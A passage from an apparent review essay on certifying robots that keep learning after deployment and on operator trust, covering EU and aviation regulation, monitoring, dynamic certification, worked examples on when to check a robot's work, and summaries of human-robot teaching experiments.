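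Performance can also decline gradually. If the plan lets each version be up to half a percentage point worse than the one before, a robot that starts with a 95% success rate could fall to 69% after 52 updates without ever failing the test. Engineers can prevent this by comparing every version with the one the regulator first approved. Regulators therefore need to examine the test as carefully as the list of changes.

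The AI Act contains a similar idea in Article 43(4). A provider must normally have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification". But if the system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

Article 43(4) does not settle how specifically a provider must describe changes for them to count as "determined in advance" and so be exempt from a new assessment. If a provider could write that its robot may learn any better way to do its job, the exception would remove the protection that a new assessment offers. Requiring a list of every new behaviour would make the exception almost useless, because the reason to let a robot learn is that nobody knows exactly what it will need to do. For robots, it is probably sensible to describe limits, such as a maximum speed or a set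 of permitted tasks, and leave the behaviour within them open.

The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that it can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. These rules require the manufacturer to set limits on the robot's learning before selling it, but they don't require anyone to predict what the robot will learn.

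A regulator can approve limits on a robot's behavior or a test that each update must pass. If engineers have proved that the robot cannot exceed its limits, the regulator does not have to rely on someone catching each bad update, as it would with a test. A test can often work for medical software because the company can try each version on stored patient data before anyone depends on it. A robot that learns while holding one end of a heavy panel updates during use, with no pause to test the new version first.

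### Monitoring in use and dynamic certification

Even a well-chosen limit can depend on an assumption that later proves wrong, so regulators also want information from systems in use. The FAA already includes approved frozen models in its programme for monitoring aircraft in service. It thinks learning AI may need new regulations, perhaps for active monitoring or "recurrent certification", in which the system would have to requalify periodically. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

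The Machinery Regulation requires that safety software be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and that the manufacturer ensure the data remain available for a year. These records could help investigators find out whether a robot changed before an accident, but they are less useful for preventing one unless somebody is checking them.

Monitoring can work well for common failures. Suppose Baxter makes 500 handovers a day and drops about five parts, but after an update it drops an average of 15. If the factory investigates whenever Baxter drops 12 or more parts in a day, it will get a false alarm on fewer than 1% of normal days and have about an 80% chance of noticing the change on the first day. But if an injury happens once in a million handovers, the same factory would wait five and a half years, on average, to see the first one. It would have to watch for warning signs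 instead, such as people standing closer to the arm or a safety monitor intervening more often.

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2023), Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu propose that authorities approve a system for particular uses in particular contexts, and revise those approvals as they learn more. For example, an authority might first allow a hospital robot to carry laundry through the basement at night. If it does well, the authority could allow it in the public corridors, and later during the day. If it starts to block the lifts, the authority could withdraw approval for the corridors but still allow it in the basement.

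Approving a robot's uses gradually, as evidence accumulates, is more flexible than a single yes or no. It also suits the evidence that developers can realistically collect, since a few hundred hours in a basement may justify a few more uses there but are little evidence of how the robot would behave in a crowded ward. The approach also applies to frozen robots, because an authority can become more confident about them in the same way.

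Learning makes the scheme harder to run because the robot's controller may have changed by the time it has earned access to the corridors. Without a fixed monitor or a limit on what it can learn, the robot could gain permissions based on behaviour it no longer shows.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a certificate based on a snapshot before deployment is a poor match for systems that change. They want developers to link each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that keep the evidence valid. If the hospital polishes its floors, the robot's braking tests may no longer count, while the evidence that its camera can recognise people may be unaffected. If the robot retrains the network behind its camera, the recognition evidence may no longer count, while the braking tests may still be valid. An authority could use such a record to see what to check again, which could make frequent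 reviews much cheaper. Their proposal is a research agenda, however, and researchers still have to develop reliable rules for deciding when old evidence is no longer valid.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) also proposes continuous safety assurance throughout a system's life. Neither proposal gives a manufacturer a legal right to sell a learning robot. An authority that adopted one would need staff to review evidence throughout the robot's life, access to the developer's data, and the power to restrict the robot quickly. It would also have to decide what happens to a hospital that depends on a robot when that robot loses permission to use the corridors.

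Regulators already retest people who keep learning, such as airline pilots, who must pass regular skills tests throughout their careers. This gives some support to recurrent certification for robots, but pilots do not usually change how they fly overnight, and examiners know from long experience how pilots' skills decline. A robot updated weekly would go through about 26 new versions between six-monthly tests, and if one of them behaved differently, the person working next to the robot might well notice before the examiner did.

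## Why an incomplete proof makes the operator's trust matter

Whenever the robot starts a job, the operator has to decide whether to leave it alone, watch it or do the job themselves, and they cannot wait for the next six-monthly test before deciding. The evidence behind the robot's certificate leaves some risk and may not address that decision.

Few operators have the time or training to study that evidence anyway. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when complexity or unexpected situations make a complete understanding impractical. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) similarly argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that we need to trust people and institutions because guarantees are incomplete, and that we do not need trust where we have proofs.

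This also applies to a frozen robot. But someone who works with a frozen robot can rely on experience, because a robot that handled the last hundred boxes will probably handle the next similar one. That inference is weaker if the robot is still learning, because the controller that packed those boxes may no longer be in use. In a team, the operator's decision also affects colleagues who depend on the robot's work. This is probably why the UNSW researchers claim that trust becomes critical.

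The argument applies only where the operator has a choice. The learning drone's controller issued a hundred commands a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. A person could decide only whether to let the drone fly and when to stop it.

### When to leave the robot alone

Suppose a robot packs orders in a warehouse. The operator can check an order in 2 minutes, which is always enough to find and correct a mistake. If nobody notices a mistake, the order comes back later and requires 50 minutes of work. When the robot gets a fraction $p$ of its orders wrong, not checking them adds an average of $50p$ minutes of work per order. This is less than the 2 minutes a check takes only if $p$ is below 4%.

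The operator has seen 2 mistakes in 100 orders, so they estimate a rate of 2% and sensibly leave the robot alone. Then an update raises the true rate to 8%, and nobody tells them. If they go on counting every order equally, their estimate after $n$ more orders will be about

$$\frac{2 + 0.08n}{100 + n}$$

The overall mistake rate reaches 4% when $n = 50$. By then about four more orders have come back, which makes 6 mistakes in 150 orders. Those four mistakes took up 200 minutes, while checking all 50 orders would have taken 100.

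A longer record makes the problem worse. If the operator had seen 20 mistakes in 1,000 orders, they would need about 500 more orders before their estimate reached 4%. They can react sooner by counting only recent orders. The table assumes that mistakes occur at exactly the average rate.

| Orders the operator counts | Orders after the update before the estimate reaches 4% | Minutes lost compared with checking them all |
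|---|---|---|
| All, starting with a record of 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| All, starting with a record of 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Only the latest 100 | 33 | 66 |
| Only the latest 50 | 17 | 34 |

The quicker methods also cause more false alarms. If the robot had not changed and still got 2% of orders wrong, an estimate based on the latest 50 orders would have a 26% chance of being 4% or higher, because two mistakes are enough. With the latest 100 orders, the chance would be 14%.

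An operator who is told about the update can check the next 50 orders straight away, which takes 100 minutes. Checking saves 200 minutes if the mistake rate has risen to 8%, but only 50 if it is still 2%. It is therefore worthwhile only if the operator thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the update raised the rate to 8%. Where most updates are harmless, being told only that the software has changed is not enough to justify checking. The operator also needs to know which jobs the update affects and how well the new version did in tests.

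When a robot learns while it works, there may be no obvious time to send such a message. Suppose its mistake rate rises steadily from 2% to 8% over 100 orders and then stays there. The true rate passes 4% after 33 orders, but an operator who counts every order equally will not estimate it at 4% until about the 125th.

Trust can also lag behind an improvement. An operator who has seen 8 mistakes in 100 orders will check everything. If the robot then learns to get only 2% of orders wrong, the operator will need to see about 200 more orders before their estimate falls to 4%. Each of those checks takes 2 minutes and saves an average of 1, so the operator loses about 200 minutes overall.

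All these calculations assume that the operator eventually hears about every mistake. If returned orders go to another department, an operator who leaves the robot alone could keep an estimate of 2% indefinitely.

### Mistakes that move, and mistakes that other people pay for

An update can make a robot better on average but harder to work with. Suppose half the orders are glass and half are tins. The robot gets 10% of the glass orders wrong and 1% of the tins, so the operator checks only the glass. Over 100 orders, the checks take 100 minutes and the unnoticed mistakes add 25. An update then cuts the error rate for glass to 1% but raises the rate for tins to 6%. The overall error rate falls from 5.5% to 3.5%, but if the operator still checks only the glass, the total time doubles from 125 minutes to 250.

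*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes this kind of problem in software that advises people. In one example, a doctor learns over a year that an AI system gives good advice about elderly patients. An update that ignores what she has learned can make the doctor and the system perform worse together, even if the system is more accurate. The researchers propose adding a term to the training objective that lets developers trade some accuracy for consistency with users' expectations. For a robot, it might be simpler to tell the operator to check the tins instead of the glass, which would bring the time back to 125 minutes, but someone would first have to discover that the mistakes had moved from the glass to the tins.

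The right decision also depends on whose time is counted. If the operator and two colleagues each lose 50 minutes to every unnoticed mistake, the total is 150 minutes and the break-even rate falls to about 1.3%. When a robot gets 2% of orders wrong, the operator therefore saves time by not checking its work, but the team as a whole loses time, and the colleagues may not know that nobody is checking.

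### Failures too rare or too fast to judge from experience

Now suppose that one kind of failure could wreck equipment and set work back by 50,000 minutes. Leaving the robot alone saves time overall only if this happens less than once in 25,000 orders. By the $3/n$ rule, the operator would need to see 75,000 orders without such a failure to be 95% confident of that. At 200 orders a day, this would take more than a year, and a robot updated weekly would have gone through about 50 versions by then.

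In safety-critical work, the operator's decision has the gravest consequences, but their own experience helps them least in making it. For rare disasters, they have to depend mainly on what engineers have proved and tested. This complicates the claim that trust matters most in such work.

Watching is also useless if the robot can do harm faster than a person can react. If a robot arm can hit someone a fifth of a second after it starts to move the wrong way, a sceptical operator standing beside it with a hand near the stop button is no safer than a trusting one. Either operator can protect themselves only by staying out of reach or by relying on a limit that engineers have built into the arm.

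Trust also does not make the robot safer. After the bad update, the packing robot gets 8% of its orders wrong whatever the operator thinks of it. An accurate opinion of the robot helps the operator catch those mistakes, so it is worth helping operators judge the robot well, but this does not justify approving a robot that engineers could have made safer.

### Treating operator trust as part of certification

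Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) argue in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* that certification should cover the operator's trust as well as the machine. Their best argument is that certification already depends on the operator. Aviation authorities count on a pilot, on board or remote, to deal with dangers that nobody has tested for. If the safety case assumes that the pilot will step in, it can fail when the pilot trusts the system so much that they stop watching it.

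Lyons and colleagues, who worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Georgia Tech, would start with transparency, so that operators understand what the system is for, what it can sense, how its task is progressing, how it makes decisions and how it shares the work with people. A car's satellite navigation does some of this when it displays the route and reports that it has lost its signal. A screen on the packing robot could show that the robot has not handled a certain kind of bottle since its last update. Explanations of how a system makes decisions can overload people during a demanding task, so Lyons and colleagues would mostly give those explanations in training.

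The operator and the system would then practise together in increasingly difficult scenarios. Instructors would help a lot at first, perhaps by slowing events down or pointing out something the operator had missed, then gradually withdraw that help. The scenarios would include tasks the system does badly and periods of poor communications, because an operator who has only seen the system succeed has no way to learn its limits.

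Lyons and colleagues say that transparency can "verify" a system's trustworthiness and that scenarios can "validate" the operator's trust, but neither method provides a mathematical proof. They want to keep the existing requirements for software, but hope that evidence about operators will make them less burdensome to meet. That hope needs caution, because good training can justify less concern about mistakes that the operator has time to catch, but it cannot replace a speed limit on an arm that moves too fast for anyone to stop.

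Training, like a proof, goes out of date as the controller changes. An operator who practised with the first version may be working with the fortieth. Lyons and colleagues partly address this by supporting systems that check their own behaviour against built-in limits and report the results to the operator. They also recommend that designers be able to trace a system's behaviour back to its code, but the FAA says engineers cannot do this with thousands of learned weights, and Lyons and colleagues admit that neural networks are among the hardest designs to understand. Their article is a proposal, and they did not test whether operators trained this way make better decisions.

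In the US National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), an expert committee wrote that verification, validation and certification are "necessary but not sufficient" for people to trust advanced systems that adapt. It argued that trust is a perception people build from evidence and experience, much as they do with other people. The committee recommended limiting what these systems can do, continuing to monitor them, and giving them more authority as confidence grows. It compared this to how the FAA let twin-engine airliners fly further from the nearest airport as engines proved more reliable.

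It is easy to accept that verification is not sufficient for trust, because an operator can distrust a certified machine. But it is necessary only for well-founded trust. People often trust machines that nobody has verified, and the committee itself warned that operators come to rely too much on automation. The comparison with airliners is also weaker for a robot that learns, because learning can change the robot after it has built up a good record, whereas an engine's design stays the same between flights.

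The committee cited a 2011 survey in which 8% of people supported automated passenger flights with no pilot on board, but 77% supported them if a pilot was on board and could intervene. This suggests that many people want someone able to take over. But the respondents could not yet choose to board such an aircraft. O'Neill warns that what people say about trust can differ from what they do, and thinks their actions are better evidence when they have real alternatives. A worker whose employer assigns them to a robot may have no real alternative, so the fact that they stay beside it is poor evidence that they trust it.

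If engineers stop at a proof, operators' distrust can undo some of its benefit. *The Trust-Safety Divide*, by Salehi Fathabadi, gives a hypothetical example. Engineers might prove that an automatic train control system never causes a collision under specified track conditions, but if its operators cannot understand its decisions, they may override it and make the railway less safe.

Salehi Fathabadi proposes verifying trust along with safety. An action would count as trustworthy if it was safe, predictable for the task and explainable to the particular user. Engineers may be able to prove something concrete, such as that a robot always signals before it changes speed, but researchers would need experiments to find out whether people then rely on the robot sensibly. Salehi Fathabadi accepts the need for such studies.

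Designers can also raise trust without making a robot any better. Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, distinguish "hard" assurances, the evidence engineers use for certification, from "soft" ones, meant to influence users. They want designers to aim soft assurances at what people do instead of what they report, because the two can differ. In one study they describe, feedback about an automated system's performance raised the trust that people reported, but their behaviour did not match. In the warehouse, a good display would get the operator to check orders when the mistake rate is above 4% and to stop checking when it is below. If the robot had just got worse, a higher score on a trust questionnaire would not show that the display was working.

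### Whether "trust" is the right word

The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI and rejects the idea of AI as a copilot. It would treat most of this as a matter of human factors, the study of how people use equipment, where aviation has long experience. It insists that a pilot must understand the system's modes and malfunctions.

Operators still have to decide whether to rely on the system, whatever vocabulary is used. The FAA needs pilots to know when to depend on it and when to take over. If the system learns, its malfunctions may change, and the pilot's understanding can go out of date. Researchers can study this problem as one of human factors or of trust.

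The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. On his account, trust requires confidence that someone will do a job, but that person must also act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation and be capable of betraying us. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats women fairly only because he fears legal penalties. His employees can rely on him while that fear lasts, but they have no reason to trust him. In another borrowed example, a robot driver will not run a red light when its passenger needs to get his wife to hospital. Ryan says the passenger can only be disappointed, because the robot was never in a position to betray him.

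Some philosophers use the word "trust" more loosely. Ryan discusses Mark Coeckelbergh, who allows a "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to us as something like another person, and Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani, who hold that people can trust a network of humans and machines. Ryan replies that someone who buys through eBay trusts the company and the people who run it, but only relies on the website. He worries that talk of trusting the software itself will let the company avoid responsibility.

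Israelsen and Ahmed point to many studies in which people developed trust in machines. These findings do not refute Ryan, who would call that trust misplaced, because psychologists are measuring people's attitudes and he is asking whether a machine can deserve trust.

The two definitions of trust that dominate research on robots don't require the robot to care about anyone, so Ryan's objection to them is mainly about the word "trust". If we replace that word with "willingness to rely" throughout the warehouse example, the operator still has to compare the mistake rate with 4%.

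That comparison may seem too mechanical to count as trust. Alberto Giubilini, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, raises this doubt about the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo's definition of trust between artificial agents, in which one agent calculates another's success rate and trusts it if the rate is above a threshold. If there were a reliable record of the packing robot's current version, a spreadsheet could do the same calculation and the operator could follow the result. The operator needs to use judgement when the record is short or out of date, as it often is with a learning robot.

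Ryan's distinction is more useful for deciding whom the operator should hold responsible. The operator depends on the company that updates the robot to tell them when it has changed, even when the news is bad. That company can act in good faith or hide a problem, so the operator can trust it in Ryan's full sense. If the company knew that the update had raised the mistake rate to 8% and kept quiet, then the company, not the robot, betrayed the operator.

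## Experiments with people who watch or teach a learning robot

The operator in the warehouse raised or lowered their estimate as they saw mistakes. Real people may instead stick to a first impression, give a robot credit for trying, or trust it more because they taught it themselves. Researchers have tested these possibilities by having people teach a robot, or watch one learn, and then rate it.

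In many experiments on trust, the robot does not really learn. The researchers script its mistakes, or a hidden person controls it. This lets them show every participant the same progress, but it also means the robot always improves as planned, whereas one that learns from its users might not improve at all.

### A robot that really learned, and sometimes forgot

Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, used a robot that did learn. Sixty students at the University of Waterloo in Canada each attended five laboratory sessions, usually about six days apart, for a total of 300. In each session they taught five household objects to a Fetch, a robot with a camera and one arm, so each student had taught it 25 objects by the end. They put an object on a table, typed a name for it on a tablet and saved as many pictures as they liked. Then they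 typed the name of an object and the robot tried to point to it.

The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three learning methods. With fine-tuning, the robot trained its network only on the newest objects, so it tended to forget the older ones. With full retraining, it kept all the earlier pictures and trained on everything again. Researchers often treat its results as the best any method could achieve, but full retraining is slow, taking 20 to 30 seconds by the fifth session. The third method, CBCL, summarises each object as a few typical points and compares new pictures with them. Adding an object doesn't change the points for the old ones, and learning took less than a second.

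After every session, participants rated six statements about the robot from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statements measure trust as a reasoned judgement rather than an emotional bond. The table shows the average trust score for each method and roughly what share of the requested objects the robot found.

| Session | Trust: fine-tuning | Trust: CBCL | Trust: full retraining | Found: fine-tuning | Found: CBCL | Found: full retraining |
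|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.52 | 3.07 | 2.85 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.92 | 3.09 | 2.99 | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.76 | 2.49 | 25% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.64 | 2.41 | 25% | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 2.74 | 2.61 | 25% | 50% | 45% |

Trust in the forgetting robot fell from 2.52 to 1.51, close to the bottom of the scale, and more than half of the drop happened by the second session. With full retraining, trust did not change significantly between any two sessions. With CBCL, the only significant fall was between the first and fourth sessions.

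One of the researchers' hypotheses was that trust would fall over the sessions whichever method the robot used. They write that their data support this, but the data clearly support it only for fine-tuning. They are more careful in the abstract, where they write that trust falls if the robot forgets.

The broader hypothesis could still be true. Average trust in the fully retrained robot ended 0.24 points lower than it began. Because the study had only 20 people and their ratings varied a lot, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.3. The researchers also compared sessions using a test meant for separate groups, although the same people took part in every session. A test that compared each person's ratings across sessions might have detected smaller falls.

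Forgetting probably explains only part of the gap between the methods. After the first session, the fine-tuning group already trusted their robot 0.55 points less than the CBCL group did, although both robots had found about half of the objects and neither had earlier sessions to forget. By the fifth session the gap was 1.23 points, so the increase of about 0.7 points is a fairer estimate of how much forgetting reduced trust, compared with CBCL.

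The participants were right to trust the robot less, because it had gone from finding half of the objects to finding a quarter. It is impossible to tell whether they trusted it by the right amount, because nobody knows what trust score out of 5 a robot deserves for finding a quarter of the objects.

Other ratings changed in a similar way. On a scale from 1 to 7, the forgetting robot's competence score was 3.27 after the last session, compared with 4.49 for CBCL and 4.63 for full retraining. Its usability score fell from 73 to 59 out of 100, while the other two robots' scores did not change significantly. But people did not find the forgetting robot significantly more work to teach or feel more uncomfortable with it, so workload and discomfort would have been poor warnings that the robot was getting worse.

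### How the teachers changed the robot

CBCL and full retraining had both found more than 90% of objects correctly when researchers tested them on prepared sets of pictures or did the teaching themselves. When students did the teaching, the figure fell to about 45% to 60%. Ayub and colleagues suggest that full retraining did worse than expected because it was designed for large numbers of pictures, and participants saved only about five of each object.

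*How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot* (2023), a companion paper, concludes that the controlled tests commonly used for these methods are inadequate because real users teach in many different ways. This matters for assurance as well as trust. If a developer tests a robot's learning with expert teachers, the robot may be much less reliable when a factory's staff teach it, so even an honest test could mislead them.

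Some participants also unintentionally made the forgetting hard to see. Participants could choose which objects to ask for, and in later sessions many people with the fine-tuning robot asked mostly for new ones. For those people, the robot seemed about as accurate as CBCL. Others gave several objects the same name. If someone called a green cup, a red cup and a black mug all "cup", the robot learned the word again in several sessions and was less likely to forget it.

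Two people could therefore use the same learning method and form different opinions of it, and both could be right about their own robot. The robot is fairly useful to a person who wants only this week's objects, but it becomes less useful when that person, or a colleague who takes it over, asks for an object from the first week.

### When researchers arrange the progress

Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle of Brown University got more encouraging results from an experiment they published in 2023. They had 220 people teach a simulated robot over 15 trials, and found that trust followed the robot's progress from one trial to the next. Ayub and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that teaching can strengthen trust over time, but point out that the robot followed a program and did not learn from its teachers.

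The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because trust broadly followed the robot's performance in both. Chi and Malle's participants saw the robot improve, so their trust could grow, while the students in Waterloo saw a robot whose success rate stayed level or fell.

The CBCL robot did make progress in another sense, though. If the objects people asked for were typical, a robot that found half of them knew two or three objects after the first session and about 12 after the fifth. Trust did not rise as the robot learned more objects. People seem to have judged it by how often it found what they asked for, not by how much it had learned. That is sensible for an operator who has to decide whether to check the next job, but it means that a robot that keeps taking on new work at the same success rate may earn no extra trust.

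Experiments with a scripted robot can show how people respond to improvement, but not whether a real robot will improve. The Waterloo experiment provides evidence about both, though with less control, because the robot was not exactly the same for any two participants.

Scripts are especially helpful for studying mistakes, because researchers can decide when one happens. With conventional automation, psychologists have found that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. People might be more forgiving of a robot they have taught, as they often are of a pupil. Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots’ Errors on Human Teachers’ Trust*, expected that teachers would overlook a small mistake if the robot had clearly been improving.

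Researchers first asked 173 people to rate how serious various mistakes would be when a robot prepares food. Then 138 others taught a robot their food preferences remotely. The robot improved over several practice rounds. At the end it made no mistake, a small one or a big one, depending on the participant's group.

Even the small mistake significantly reduced the teachers' trust, and a big mistake reduced it more. Aliasghari (2021) adds, in a thesis that includes the same work, *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, that teachers' opinions of the robot had risen as it improved. So they did notice its progress, but this did not prevent its mistakes from lowering their trust.

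Such a strong reaction may be justified when the robot is learning. Suppose a robot normally fails 5% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that its latest lesson damaged the skill and raised the failure rate to 50%. The teacher should then expect the next attempt to fail with a probability of 9.5%. If it does fail, the probability that the lesson did damage rises from 10% to about 53%, and the probability that the following attempt will fail rises to about 29%.

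One failure has tripled the risk. If the robot had stopped learning and had a long record of failing 5% of the time, one more failure should hardly change anyone's estimate. In the experiment, the mistake came at the end, so the teachers saw no later attempts and couldn't judge from them whether the robot had made a one-time error or had become permanently worse.

### Whether teaching itself builds trust

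Teaching a robot also means watching it closely, so any effect on trust could come from either activity. To try to separate the two, Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned participants to either interactively teach or supervise a virtual robot that was learning how to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to almost none, and participants reported their trust along the way.

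Teachers lost less trust than supervisors when the robot struggled at the start. They also trusted it more to perform well on additional tasks, and took more of the credit for its improvement. This was true even when the robot learned slowly.

The researchers controlled how the robot performed, so the teachers' extra trust did not come from having produced a better robot, and much of the credit they gave themselves was probably undeserved. Their patience turned out to be justified in this experiment because the robot became almost flawless. If it had not improved, the same patience would have been overtrust.

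This could be useful in a factory, because workers who give up on a robot after its first mistakes may never let it learn the job. It could also be dangerous, because the person who taught the robot may be the last to accept that it has become unreliable. A manager would probably be unwise to let that person alone decide when the robot is ready.

Tarakli (2025), in *Teachable Robots for Education*, compared teaching a robot with three lesser kinds of involvement and found no benefit for trust. The experiment involved 143 adults at Bielefeld University in Germany and a NAO, a small humanoid. One group taught the robot to tell circles, squares and triangles apart by marking its answers right or wrong. The robot actually learned from this feedback, which took about 15 rounds. A second group watched the experimenter teach it, a third heard only that it had been trained, and a fourth was told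 nothing about its training.

Participants rated their trust at that point. They then played a game where they had to work out the shape and colour of hidden cards. The robot offered its own answers, following the same script for every participant. It used the correct rule for shapes but a wrong one for colours, without telling the participants. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

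| Involvement in the robot's training | Reasoned trust | Emotional trust | Confidence in its shapes | Confidence in its colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the robot | 4.06 | 4.44 | 5.61 | 3.93 |
| Watched the training | 3.95 | 4.39 | 5.57 | 4.18 |
| Heard that it had been trained | 4.02 | 4.11 | 5.33 | 4.32 |
| Knew nothing about the training | 4.24 | 4.57 | 5.91 | 4.42 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, and the people who knew nothing about the training gave the highest average rating in every column. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one. For reasoned trust, teaching is unlikely to have added more than about a quarter of a point compared with knowing nothing. Teaching made people feel they had invested more of themselves in the robot, so the lack of an effect on trust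 was not simply because they hadn't noticed they were teaching.

The timing of the ratings may explain why the two experiments disagree. Chi and Malle asked about trust while their robot was still making mistakes, which is when teachers kept more of their trust. Tarakli asked after the training had finished and the robot had succeeded. If teaching mostly helps people stay patient with a struggling robot, it could easily make no difference once the robot has succeeded. Tarakli's teachers also could only confirm the correct answers. She suggests that this is why they did not feel much control over the robot or think of it as theirs. She wants longer experiments with more at stake.

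In the Waterloo experiment, every participant taught the robot, and trust in the forgetting robot still collapsed. Teaching a robot therefore does not keep people trusting it when it keeps getting worse. Teaching might have slowed the collapse, but there is no way to know without a group that only watched.

Trust can also affect how people teach a robot. In the conference poster *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) report that people switch between telling a robot what to do and judging what it has done, depending on its latest performance, its overall progress and how much they have come to trust it. With a robot that really learns, an operator's trust could therefore influence the data the robot receives and how its controller later behaves. An engineer who wants to predict how such a robot will develop has to consider the operator's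 state of mind as well as the update rule.

### Ratings that depart from performance

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2016), in *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users*, found that people tended to prefer a robot that could learn, and rated it as more capable, even when it did worse at the task. In the results so far, by contrast, people's opinions have mostly moved in the same direction as the robot's performance.

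Participants may have preferred the learning robot because they expected it to improve. That would be reasonable, since a robot that does slightly worse today but improves every day may be the better one to have next month. But they also rated its capabilities more highly, and a person who confuses what a robot might learn with what it can do now will stop supervising it too soon. Senft and colleagues measured perceived capability, not trust, so their result is more a warning about overtrust than a demonstration of it.

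This need not conflict with the low scores in Waterloo. Ayub and colleagues compared three robots that all learned, so nobody knows how their students would have rated a robot that did not learn but also found half of the objects. People may think better of a robot at first because it learns, then think less of it if it forgets.

How a robot moves can also affect people's opinions of it. In an online experiment with 167 people, Aliasghari varied where a trainee robot looked, how fast its arm moved and how it paused. These details changed how confident, proficient and eager to learn the robot appeared. A robot that learned to move faster and hesitate less might therefore seem more skilled even if it had not become more reliable.

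People also differ in how readily they trust any robot. Aliasghari and colleagues found that trust in the trainee robot was related to participants' personalities and to how much they trusted other people. In Tarakli's experiment, people who dislike uncertainty and want definite answers trusted the robot more, as did people who tend to see human qualities in things. The finding about uncertainty is a little worrying, because a learning robot creates a good deal of uncertainty for its operator, and some people may respond by deciding to trust the robot instead of checking its work.

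Trust ratings also predicted behaviour poorly. In the card game, Tarakli's participants could change their answers after seeing the robot's. Their ratings of reasoned and emotional trust together explained only 5% of the variation in how far they adopted the robot's shapes, and did not significantly predict whether they adopted its colours. They were more confident in its shapes than in its colours, so they seem to have noticed which answers were better. For an operator, telling a good skill from a bad one is probably more useful than having a high or low opinion of the robot as a whole.

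People who were more confident in their own answers were also more confident in the robot's shapes. Tarakli suggests that they may have assumed the robot reasoned as they did. More simply, they may have known the right shape and seen that the robot had it too. An operator who can do the job without the robot can check its work in the same way, but may lose that ability after years of letting the robot do the job.

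### What a single session misses

An hour-long experiment cannot show how people respond when a robot forgets what it learned a week earlier. After the first session in Waterloo, the three robots' competence ratings did not differ significantly, and the gap in trust between fine-tuning and CBCL was less than half of what it later became. The researchers could not have seen any effect of forgetting if they had stopped there. By the end of the second session, average trust in the fully retrained robot had risen slightly, from 2.85 to 2.99, just before its accuracy dropped.

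People also react to the novelty of a robot, and this reaction wears off. Most participants have never taught one, so their responses in a first session reflect the unfamiliar experience as well as the robot itself. Tarakli tried to reduce this effect with a short warm-up in which participants copied the robot's gestures, but a few minutes cannot replace several weeks of working with the robot.

Even the Waterloo experiment was short compared with a job. Each person spent around two hours in total with the robot over five laboratory sessions, the first and last on average 25 days apart. Someone who works with a learning robot full-time would pass that total on their first morning. The experiment was too short to show whether such a person's trust would settle down after a month, or whether they would stop paying attention to a robot that rarely surprises them.

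### From students to trained operators

The students in Waterloo were between 18 and 37, and only about a third of them knew how to program a robot. If the robot pointed at the wrong object, they lost only a few seconds and could teach it again. Operators in dangerous work have training, written procedures and a good reason to be careful. They may also have a supervisor who wants the job finished, and colleagues who will be hurt if they are wrong. These differences could make their trust higher or lower than the students', so the students' scores should not be applied to operators in a mine or an operating theatre.

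The robots would be different too, because no authority is likely to approve a robot for critical work if it fails half the time. Suppose instead that a robot fails once in 1,000 jobs, and that learning doubles this to twice in 1,000. An operator who gives it 100 jobs a day would see an average of 2.5 failures every 25 days before the change and 5 after it. Even if the robot had not changed, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing five or more failures in 25 days.

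The students could watch their robot's success rate halve within a few sessions, but the operator may not know that their robot has become twice as likely to fail. The Waterloo experiment therefore doesn't show that people in critical work will always notice when a learning robot gets worse and trust it less.

These laboratory experiments have enough people to compare groups, but the participants lack training and face almost no danger. NASA's F-15 flights had trained pilots and real danger, but only two pilots rated the aircraft, and they rated its handling rather than their trust in it. The flights therefore can't confirm the experiments' findings about trust.

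The experiments also didn't test teams. The students each taught their own robot and then used it alone. In a rescue crew, one person might teach the robot and another might depend on it without knowing what it had been taught or what it had since forgotten. Tarakli's participants who only watched the training, or only heard about it, are a little closer to that second person. They trusted the robot about as much as its teachers did, but it had learned only three shapes and had no time to forget them.

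Many participants mostly asked for new objects, so they had little chance to discover what the robot had forgotten. This finding seems the most likely to carry over to operators, and it doesn't depend on the participants being students. An operator also has little chance to notice forgetting when a robot spends months on routine work and rarely has to do some of the tasks it learned first. If one of those tasks is shutting a valve during a fire, the operator's trust may rest on a demonstration from months earlier. Unless somebody makes the robot practise, the operator won't find out whether it can still shut the valve until there is a fire.

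## Experiments on explanation, failure and too much trust

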